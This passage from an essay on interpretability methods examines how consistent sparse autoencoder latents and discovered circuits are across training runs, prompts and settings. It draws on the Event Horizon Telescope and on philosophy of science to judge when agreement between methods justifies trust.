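Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position*, they argue that high consistency between dictionaries is achievable and that researchers should report consistency routinely. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. This cannot be compared directly with the 42 per cent from Paulo and Belrose, which is a share above a threshold rather than an average. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

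Similarity between runs varied widely, averaging 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. This is reassuring for common concepts, but some of what researchers want to find, such as signs of deception, may be rare.

Studies differ on which SAE design is most stable. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable, with 81 per cent of latents stable in a ReLU SAE and 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with about the same number active at once. One likely reason for the disagreement is that many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs were hardly ever active, and such latents match badly, which lowers the average. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the more stable ReLU SAE reconstructed less of the variance in the activations, 83 per cent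 compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAE.

### Agreement from a tighter prior

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, made dictionaries from different training runs more similar by restricting the directions they could contain. They summarised the activations of vision models as 32,000 representative points and required every direction to be a weighted average of those points, apart from a small free adjustment. On one of these models, DINOv2, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93. The reconstructions explained almost the same share of the variance, 89.5 and 89.3 per cent.

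A tighter prior can make results agree whether or not the prior is true, much as Feng and colleagues' gas priors gave deceptively small errors for M87. The same could have happened here. In Fel and colleagues' outline of their code, each direction starts at one of the representative points, so runs that used the same points would also start with nearly the same dictionary.

Their test with known answers is better evidence. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether an SAE trained on a model's response to the collages had a separate latent for each object. The restricted dictionaries scored 94 to 96 per cent on four image models, while TopK SAEs scored 81 to 83 per cent. The restriction seems to help an SAE find real structure, at least in pictures.

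SAEs can also recover the true features accurately without being consistent with each other. Song and colleagues generated synthetic data with 80 true features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. Each dictionary matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other with an average of only 0.77. The comparison with the true features counts only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between dictionaries includes the spare ones, which can represent anything useful and so may differ between runs. A low score between runs is a reason to doubt particular latents, but it doesn't show that either dictionary missed the true features.

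### More data and larger dictionaries

The amount of training data affects an SAE's latents more than its overall quality. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table covers two SAE designs, both trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and gives the share of latents with a close match in the reference. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens.

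| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstructions and the results of probing with a single latent were close to the reference even at 5 million tokens. Anyone who judged these SAEs only by such scores would conclude that they had learned the same thing.

A latent's best available match can still be poor. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, matching by encoder directions and by dictionary directions gave the same pair of latents, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet one responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

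Dictionary size is a larger change, because the researcher chooses it and no size is obviously correct. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the second-smallest, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match among the smallest SAE's 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smallest SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

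The other 879 latents outnumber those in the smaller dictionary, so some of them must share a match. This happens when a latent splits. For example, a latent for mathematical text may become several latents for different branches of mathematics.

Latents can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty on active latents favours the nine-latent version, although "blue" and "square" may be closer to what the model uses.

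To see how common merging is, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a large one, treating each direction as an activation. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It picked correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete.

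They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic units and advise trying several sizes for each task. For a claim about one latent, this means checking whether the latent still appears at half and double the size.

### Comparing groups of latents

The EHT collaboration blurred its images before averaging them and gave up fine detail that its methods did not agree on. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is to compare groups of latents, or the subspaces they span, instead of single latents. (A subspace is a flat region such as a line or plane, with fewer dimensions than the full space.)

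Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run spanned roughly the same subspace as those from another, although few of the individual directions matched. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

They also showed how this could arise by inventing 100 features in a 32-dimensional space and putting 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, just as a map's grid lines can be drawn at any angle. In a case like this, the real finding is the plane, because the individual latents depend partly on the seed.

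Comparing groups of latents is as fair as blurring images only if the groups are not too coarse. The blur in the M87 images was about as wide as the finest detail the telescopes could resolve, but there is no comparable guide to how large a group of latents should be. An analyst could keep enlarging the groups until two dictionaries agreed. In the extreme case, both groups would span the whole space, and their perfect agreement would be uninformative.

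The real unstable latents come close to that extreme. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, they spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions. A random subspace with that many dimensions would contain, on average, about 60 per cent of any direction's squared length, so we should expect a large overlap. The classifier's success is more convincing because it had to separate the unstable latents from the rest.

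A coarse comparison is fair if the researcher fixes the groups beforehand, compares them with random groups of the same size and makes an equally coarse claim. The claim that the model represents weekdays somewhere in this plane could pass such a test. Passing would not support the claim that one particular latent means Tuesday, just as the blurred images of M87 are not evidence for the knots.

### Whether an unstable dictionary is still useful

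Many researchers would accept all of this and keep using SAEs. Paulo and Belrose themselves suggest treating a dictionary as a practical way to divide up the activations, and not necessarily as a list of the model's true features. On this view, if changing a latent reliably makes the model more polite, that effect is enough evidence, and it hardly matters whether another seed would have produced the latent. Ghosh and colleagues' results support this position, since SAEs with few matching latents did equally well on several practical tests.

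Song and colleagues reply that labelling latents takes a lot of work. If each new dictionary contains different latents, someone has to interpret them all again, and nobody can easily check a published claim about a latent. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They pooled the latents from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new dictionary made from them. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents.

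The practical defence is good for claims about what a latent does, but much weaker for claims that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to confirm, for example, that it will never lie. If about a third of the latents in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, then not finding a latent for lying in any one dictionary gives very little assurance that the model won't lie.

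### A circuit for choosing the right name

A circuit made of the model's own components does not depend on an SAE, so it could survive a change of method even when SAE latents do not. The most studied example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". GPT-2 small usually completes this one with "Anna".

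In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task made up of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades the evidence for this circuit, calls it the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field.

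To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many prompts. The circuit's 26 heads still produced 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. According to Mechanistic Validity, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that this figure fell below 50 per cent with other kinds of replacement.

This sensitivity arises because an average over many IOI prompts still contains whatever those prompts have in common, such as the form of the sentence, so the circuit gets that information without having to compute it. Other replacements remove more of that information. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites related work by Zhang and Nanda (2024), which showed that the results of patching depend on the prompt that supplies the replacement.

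Mechanistic Validity makes the more basic objection that Wang and colleagues found the circuit mainly by intervening on activations and then judged it by the same method. If such interventions push the model into an abnormal state, both steps could be wrong in the same way. An astronomer would have a similar problem if they chose settings because they fit the closure phases and then presented the good fit as confirmation.

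### What a new batch of prompts changes

Researchers now usually search for circuits automatically, often with fast gradient-based methods like the one tested in *InterpBench*. These methods score each edge, or connection between components, by its effect on the task and keep the highest-scoring ones.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how stable the results are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them.

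One experiment used 100 versions of each set of prompts, each made by drawing from the set at random, so that some prompts appeared twice and others not at all. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap have about 72 edges in common.

When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts instead of redrawing them, the average overlap was 0.80. This average excludes the verb task, which they did not paraphrase, so comparing it with the average for redrawn prompts is not strong evidence that circuits are robust to wording. It would also be strange if rewording the prompts changed a circuit less than redrawing them.

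Some of the variation comes from the model rather than the fast estimates. On GPT-2 small, the researchers also calculated exact scores for every edge. An edge's exact score typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With a fast estimate, the variation was often larger than the average.

### What a change of settings changes

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings. The table shows their results for the greater-than task on the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last column is calculated from the circuits' sizes and Jaccard indices.

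| Settings | Edges | Error | Jaccard index | Edges also in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: replace with average activations, add up scores | 28 | 0.19 | 1 | 28 |
| Replace with activations from an altered prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| The same, but take the median score | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |
| Altered prompt, gradients at two points only | 16 | 0.20 | 0.419 | 13 |
| Altered prompt, gradient at one point | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |
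| Altered prompt, gradients along a path between activations | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
| Average activations for each position in the prompt | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 | 14 |

The Jaccard index makes some of these circuits look more different than they are. The circuit in the second row has an index of only 0.571 because it is smaller than the reference circuit, but all 16 of its edges belong to the reference. Two other circuits also consist mostly of edges from the reference.

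The circuits that share 3 and 4 edges with the reference are a real disagreement, because their error is nearly the same as the reference's. A researcher who had used only one of these settings would have reported a largely different mechanism and could not have detected this from the error. The XOR experiments showed the same ambiguity, and here it occurs in a language model with a billion weights.

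The IOI results for the same model are less informative. The circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69 per cent of the prompts. If none of the circuits works, their disagreement is weak evidence about whether good circuits would agree.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts. Given the greater-than results, it may also be useful to count the edges that appear under every setting, since a small set of shared edges can be a sound finding even when the full circuits differ.

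### Better scores and different wordings

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced part of the instability to how a popular method calculates its scores. The method changes the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original and measures the gradient at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation.

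Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first step and from 9 to 10 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 3. The method multiplies the average gradient, 2, by the total change, 10, to give a score of 20. But the gradient of 3 applied to only 1 of those 10 units. Wu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 1 × 9 + 3 × 1, or 12.

With this correction, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as before and were about as faithful. So some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured was an artefact of the scoring.

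Wording still affected the circuits. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task using different sentence templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. For IOI, too, different templates led to different circuits. Averaging over prompts, as Méloux and colleagues did, could hide such groups, which may be why their paraphrased prompts gave such similar circuits.

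If the model really uses different edges for different wordings, the variation is a property of the model, just as the turning of M87's bright side was a real change in the source. But then "the circuit for IOI" is too broad a claim, and such claims can mislead in practice. When Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

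They also found that some alarming faithfulness scores are harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's. If the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.42, they differ by 0.08 and the ratio is 0.84. If the full model's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, they also differ by 0.08, but the ratio is 5. The worst scores in their experiments mostly came from prompts on which the full model's effect was close to zero.

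### Changing the whole method

Most of these experiments vary one method. A stronger test is to apply methods with different assumptions to the same question, as the EHT did with CLEAN and RML. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues covered several methods but mainly ranked them by score, which does not show whether their explanations agree.

Replication by other organisations can show whether a method works on other models. In 2025 several organisations reproduced attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another as a model answers a single prompt. But like a rerun of the EHT's own scripts, these replications are unlikely to expose a false assumption, because they rely on transcoders too.

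Separate teams have sometimes reached different conclusions about the same mechanism. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of how small networks multiply elements of a mathematical group. In a third paper, another team worked out what each experiment could and could not have detected. They found that each explanation was partly right and that the earlier experiments had not been comparable.

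The most independent check on the IOI circuit comes from the weights. Mechanistic Validity reports that the matrices of the main copying heads have the structure that copying names would require. Analysing the weights does not replace any activations, so it would not go wrong in the way that patching might.

As with the image of M87, it makes sense to judge each part of the claim separately.

| Claim about GPT-2 small | What a change of method does to it |
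|---|---|
| Certain heads copy names to the output | Patching and the weights agree |
| The model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other | Both methods fit the account, but the link between detecting and suppressing rests partly on the order of the layers |
| The circuit consists of these 26 heads | Uncertain, because some are backups that matter mainly when the main copying heads are switched off |
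| The circuit produces 87 per cent of the preference for the right name | The figure falls below 50 per cent with other replacements |
| One circuit handles the task however the sentence is worded | Different templates led to different circuits |

Mechanistic Validity also estimates that the heads found by patching and those found from the weights overlap by about 0.61. It notes on the same page that nobody has reported a systematic comparison, so the estimate deserves little trust. The 87 per cent figure has no published confidence interval either. Redrawing the original prompts a hundred times would provide one, and this would take little compute because GPT-2 small is a small model.

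## What agreement between methods proves

All three of the EHT's scripts found a ring in M87, and patching and weight analysis both indicate that certain heads in GPT-2 copy names. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when agreement between separate methods justifies more trust in a finding, and one of them has applied the sceptics' case to the EHT's images.

### The argument from coincidence

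Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The results agreed, and Perrin took this as evidence that atoms are real. If atoms did not exist, each measurement would have gone wrong for its own reasons, and unrelated errors would have been very unlikely to produce the same number. Doboszewski and Elder cite this as a classic example of a robust result.

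They also borrow a distinction from Kent Staley, the philosopher behind the "weakening strategy". The strength of a claim is how well the data support it if the analysis's assumptions are true. Its security is how well it would hold up if one of those assumptions were false. Agreement between methods mainly adds security.

A retracted discovery shows how a claim can look strong while depending entirely on one assumption. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team announced that it had found a pattern in the oldest light in the universe, and attributed it to gravitational waves from the universe's first moments. Dust can produce the same pattern, and the team had subtracted the dust's contribution using a single model. Later that year, data from the Planck satellite showed that the model was inadequate and that dust could explain the whole signal.

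Some features of a result can be more secure than others. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), which Doboszewski and Elder helped to write, compares the size of the EHT's rings to global warming, which climate models agree on. It compares the knots in the images of Sgr A\* to regional rainfall, for which the models' predictions are less stable.

### The objection that at most one model is true

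In 1991 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepted the argument from coincidence for instruments but rejected it for models. Two thermometers can both work properly, but two contradictory models of an economy cannot both be true, so comparing the models is like comparing two thermometers when at most one works. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a similar objection in 1993 to the biologist Richard Levins, who had written that truth lies at "the intersection of independent lies". They held that we can rely on a prediction shared by several models only if we know that one of the models is true.

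In 2020, Galina Weinstein applied Cartwright's objection to the EHT. Weinstein argues that we learn nothing from the agreement of the three pipelines if the correct way to reconstruct the image is a fourth pipeline that nobody has run and that would show no shadow.

No number of pipelines can rule out this possibility, so agreement is never proof. But it is still evidence, unless the three pipelines were just as likely to agree on a ring when there was none. A method can also be reliable without being strictly true. Newton's theory of gravity is false in its details, but its predictions of when eclipses happen would still match those of a more accurate theory. Doboszewski and Elder point to recent philosophy that treats models as tools, which researchers should judge by how well they serve a purpose.

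In a 2025 paper, McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that agreement between models adds no knowledge. They say it is a logical truth that a set of assumptions implies a result, and a perfect reasoner would have known it all along. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real scientists are not perfect reasoners and can learn which assumptions a result depends on.

For example, a model of predators and prey predicts that a poison that kills both in proportion to their numbers will leave more prey and fewer predators. The first derivation assumed that the prey could not hide. Modellers later derived the same result for prey that could, which showed that the result did not depend on that assumption. This made them more confident that it came from the way the two populations depend on each other.

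This is a modest gain. Lehtinen concedes that agreement is not direct evidence about any real population, and that the gain is negligible if everyone already expected that changing the assumption would make no difference. Agreement raises the probability of a result but does not necessarily make it high, and Lehtinen thinks many of the critics' objections hold against anyone who claims more.

The EHT's surveys of settings similarly reran scripts with different regularisers on the same 2017 data. This showed that the ring was not a product of one particular regulariser, but it added no new evidence about the sky.

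### Imaging programs as instruments

Doboszewski and Elder answer Weinstein more directly. They argue that an imaging program is not a model of the black hole, so it cannot be true or false in the way Cartwright's objection requires. The same program can reconstruct a disk, a ring or a swirl of simulated gas. In a test before 2019, EHT researchers used their programs to reconstruct a picture of Frosty the Snowman. Katie Bouman, who worked on the EHT's imaging, described the algorithms to Doboszewski and Elder as "a part of the telescope". On this view, running three algorithms is like observing with three instruments.

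This seems mostly right, but instruments and models are harder to separate than the argument suggests. CLEAN assumes that the sky consists of points. The prior that Feng and colleagues learned from simulations of black holes is close to a model of M87, which is why imaging with it reconstructed a disk badly. A program should count as an instrument to the extent that its output changes when the source does. The snowman is therefore good evidence, since nobody had designed the programs to reconstruct one.

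### Agreement without independence

Staley calls it spurious convergence when methods agree but one of them would have given the same result whatever the data. Doboszewski and Elder mention a possible case involving M87. General relativity predicts that the bright ring contains a series of thinner rings, formed by light that has travelled part or all of the way around the black hole before escaping. In 2022 Broderick and colleagues reported detecting the first of these, using several versions of a technique called hybrid imaging (not Miyoshi and colleagues' hybrid mapping). Tiede and colleagues argued the same year that the technique is prone to false detections. If they are right, agreement between its versions is very weak evidence that the thinner ring was detected.

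The remedy is to check that the methods don't all show a feature when it is absent. Staley calls this discriminant validation. The EHT's scripts passed such a check when they reconstructed the invented disk without adding a hole.

Methods can also agree because their assumptions overlap. Marie Gueguen described an example from cosmology in 2020. Simulations of the dark matter haloes around galaxies gave the same result over a range of settings, but the agreement came from a numerical artefact, an error in how the simulations did their calculations. Gueguen concluded that such agreement is not enough to show that a result is correct.

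Doboszewski and Elder reply that the simulations' result was never robust enough, because they agreed only within part of the range of possible settings. This describes the case fairly, but it is less helpful to a researcher who has not yet discovered the artefact. If we decide that methods were too similar only after they have misled us, we can't use robustness to detect the problem in advance. The EHT had a better safeguard in its invented sources, which showed, for example, that every script made thin rings too wide.

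### What a shared flaw costs

A short calculation shows how much an overlap matters. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be real or an artefact, so the odds that it is real are 1 to 1. Each method always reports the feature if it is real, and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. A positive report is then five times as likely if the feature is real, so one report raises the odds to 5 to 1, and three independent reports raise them to 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1.

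Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the methods share a flaw that would make all of them report an artefact. If the feature isn't real, the probability that all three report it anyway is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^3 = 0.1072$$

The first term covers the shared flaw, and the second covers three separate mistakes without it. The odds are now 1 to 0.1072, or about 9 to 1. For $n$ methods, a probability $q$ of a shared flaw and a false alarm rate $f$, the odds are

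$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)f^n}$$

As $n$ grows, $f^n$ shrinks towards zero but $q$ stays the same, so the odds can never exceed $1/q$.

| Methods that agree | Odds if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 25 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 125 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 625 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 10 | about 10 million to 1 | just under 10 to 1 |

Adding a fourth method with the same potential flaw hardly changes the odds, but adding one that could not have the flaw raises them from 9:1 to about 47:1. The added method doesn't need to be better than the others to have this effect, as it also gives a false alarm one time in five.

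Testing the methods on a known case also helps. Suppose the flaw, if it exists, has an 80 per cent chance of producing the feature in an invented source that lacks it. If none of the methods reports the feature there, the probability of the flaw falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the three original reports are then worth about 34 to 1. The test with the disk did roughly this for the ring in M87, although nobody knows the real probabilities.

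The starting odds that a finding is real also matter. If a researcher looks through thousands of latents and picks the most striking, the finding could easily be an accident. If the odds were 1 to 100 before the comparison, a 10 per cent chance that the methods share a flaw keeps the odds below 1 to 10, however many methods agree.

### Whether a sparse autoencoder is an instrument

Doboszewski and Elder's reply to Weinstein is harder to make for SAEs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the SAE's assumptions about directions and sparsity amount to a theory of how networks represent concepts. Some designs, such as TopK and JumpReLU, add to this theory by discarding small values, which makes sense only if weakly active concepts are rarely important.

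CLEAN also makes an assumption that is false of most sources, but astronomers use its list of points only to build a picture, in which they measure something else, such as the diameter of a ring. They could measure that just as well in a picture made of pixels. Interpretability researchers often report the SAE's list itself as a discovery. When they say that a model has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge because an SAE has a latent for it, they treat the parts that the method uses as parts of the model. An astronomer would make the same mistake by claiming that M87 consists of the points CLEAN placed.

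Cartwright's objection therefore applies to some uses of SAEs. A small dictionary that separates "blue" from "square" and a larger one that combines them cannot both be the list of the model's basic concepts. The two dictionaries may still agree on many other latents, but both are built on the assumption that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at once, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model's concepts take that form.

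The objection is much weaker when the researcher uses the SAE only to find something and then measures it in another way. Suppose a researcher uses a latent to find a plane in activation space, and swapping the part of the activations that lies in that plane changes the model's answer from "Tuesday" to "Friday". That finding would hold even if the model had no separate concept for each latent in the plane.

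The evidence that SAEs work is also weaker than the evidence for the EHT's imaging programs, because most tests of SAEs with invented features used data that satisfied the SAEs' main assumption. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks also suggest that agreement between SAEs could be spurious. If two SAEs both found easily described latents in such a network, their results would agree about something that training had not put there.

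### What interpretability researchers can measure

In other respects, interpretability researchers are in a far better position than the EHT collaboration. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point as precisely as they like. They compare such a researcher to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe. The EHT collaboration could not alter part of M87 to see how the ring changed, and had to wait a year for its next observations.

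Interventions are particularly useful against shared flaws because they provide a different kind of data, like the second measurement that determined $x$ and $y$. New text can also help. If a researcher suspects that three methods agree only because all the French examples came from newspapers, they can write some French recipes and check whether the finding still holds.

But interpretability has no equivalent of the Fourier formula, which gives the visibilities for any imagined sky. A researcher can calculate a model's activations from its weights, but not from a hypothesis such as "the model represents weekdays as a circle". Many different sets of weights could fit that hypothesis, and nobody knows which of them training would produce.

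Researchers have not settled what a concept inside a network is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers have to propose both to explain what they can observe. They also think the whole field rests on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. The EHT's researchers could measure M87's ring without assuming that M87 would be easy to understand.

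### Two algorithms that pass the same test

M87 had one appearance at the time of the EHT's observations. It is less clear that a network's behaviour has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, at least in principle. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match what the network computes at each layer, a stricter standard than matching its outputs. Méloux and colleagues applied a similarly strict standard in their XOR experiments, but it did not narrow the candidates to one explanation.

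The two algorithms they tested by hand each compute two intermediate values and combine them. One computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both are true. The other computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | Output |
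|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test the first algorithm, a researcher chooses a set of neurons that might represent "at least one". They run the network on the inputs 0, 0 but replace those neurons' activations with the ones from a run on 1, 1. According to the algorithm, "at least one" is now 1 and "not both" is still 1, so the output should be 1. This is a demanding prediction because neither pair of inputs gives that output on its own. The main run and the replacement each have four possible inputs, which makes 16 combinations for each intermediate value. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of combinations on which the network and the algorithm give the same output, and Méloux and colleagues accepted only a perfect score.

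Both algorithms scored one, although their claims cannot both hold for the same neurons. If the same neurons represented "only the first", the replacement above would change nothing and the output would stay 0. Both claims can hold for different neurons, because the network contains more structure than either algorithm needs, and no experiment tested the two claims against each other on the same neurons.

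### How many of the explanations really differ

Méloux and colleagues also give the full results for a second network of the same size, for which they tested all 56 formulas. Only four had a placement that passed, and these are so similar that the search came close to finding a single algorithm. One is the "at least one, and not both" algorithm. Another uses "neither" and "both" in the same neurons, which is the same algorithm with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two add a redundant step to these. The main uncertainty was about location, since either of two neurons in the first layer could represent "at least one".

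Starting from circuits gave a very different impression, because the same network had 59 circuits that computed XOR perfectly and 114,230 ways to interpret them. To interpret a neuron, the researchers choose a cut-off, count activations on one side as 1 and on the other as 0, then find a logic gate that fits. They list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, which use only six different sets of cut-offs.

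The four interpretations that share a set differ only in cases that never arise. For example, one neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the layer below. If "neither" is 1, "not both" must be 1 too, so the neuron never receives 0 and 1 in that order. Computing OR and copying the first input give different results only in that case, so ordinary runs can't show which one the neuron does. A researcher could force those values and see what the neuron does, but that would put the network in a state it never reaches by itself.

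The six sets of cut-offs give different accounts. With one cut-off, a neuron in the second layer responds only to the inputs 1, 1. With another, it responds to both 0, 0 and 1, 1. The neuron has three levels of activity, and an explanation in 0s and 1s has to merge two of them, so both versions are incomplete, though neither is wrong.

Near-duplicates therefore inflate some of the large totals in these experiments. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of placements that passed the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. We don't know how many of those placements describe really different computations. The experiment with handwritten digits is also a smaller step up than it sounds, because all 3,209 circuits were in a small final section of the network with three neurons per layer. Méloux and colleagues reason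 that the full network must have either no valid circuit or at least that many.

Still, the two algorithms in the first network show that several explanations can pass the same test, and the three-level neuron suggests that the right explanation depends on how much detail a researcher wants. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that a network can only be interpreted "at a given scale of precision". Two methods that work at different scales may therefore disagree without either being wrong.

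This limits what the odds calculation can do, because it compared two mutually exclusive possibilities, a real feature and an artefact. Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses are mutually exclusive. M87 either has a ring or doesn't, but a network may use both of two proposed algorithms. Ten methods could then agree that it uses the first without giving any reason to doubt that it also uses the second.

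### Whether usefulness is enough

One response is to stop looking for a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, much like the practical defence of unstable SAEs, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same outcome for every experiment, so physicists use whichever is convenient.

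The view has already come up in a dispute about patching. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that changing activations along a chosen direction can switch on a normally dormant pathway. The experiment then appears to reveal how the network works but shows something the network does not usually do. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that explanations found by their method still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement goes away once each side states what it wants an explanation for.

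The comparison with mechanics is limited because the two versions of mechanics give the same predictions for every possible experiment, while two explanations of a network have usually been shown to match only on the experiments someone has run. An explanation that leaves out half of the relevant neurons can predict every output correctly until an engineer edits one of the omitted neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and any omissions have to be justified.

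An engineer can often check directly whether an explanation is useful. An auditor can't do this when judging whether a model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested, and so needs some reason to believe that the explanation describes what the model is really doing.

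## Running the check on one interpretability claim

An auditor could take a single claim through the whole check. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. Suppose someone proposes that a few of these heads make the model choose the right verb form, so that it continues "The key to the cabinets" with "is" and not "are". The results for this example are invented, but the published findings beside them are real.

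### A claim that could fail

Almost any result would be consistent with the claim "These heads handle verb agreement". A testable version needs numbers: at most 30 of the 144 heads can produce 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb, and switching those heads off removes at least half of it. The preference is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. Without the limit of 30, the claim could hardly fail, because all 144 heads together would pass.

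Lan and colleagues use an imaginary audit to show why the difference between two scores matters. In it, a paper claims that certain components help a model recognise heart attacks in patients' descriptions, because patching them raises the probability of the answer "urgent". The auditors find that patching several of these components barely changes the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", so the claim does not hold.

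The auditor also has to decide what "switching off" a head means. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that this choice changes the task the circuit has to perform. Setting the other heads' outputs to zero would require the circuit to work out that a verb comes next. Replacing those outputs with their averages over similar sentences supplies that information, so it suits a claim about choosing between singular and plural. The model's MLPs, the small networks that follow the attention heads in each layer, stay on. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) treats the 26 IOI heads in the same way.

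This stage fails if the auditor changes the definition after seeing the results. Lowering the 80 per cent to 60, for example, would fit the claim to the data. Sharing a dated copy of the definition before anyone runs a method makes such a change visible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how researchers usually find circuits by hand: they inspect activations, guess which components matter, intervene and refine the guess until a stable circuit emerges. That is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but confirming it requires different sentences from the ones used to form it.

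### Three methods and what they share

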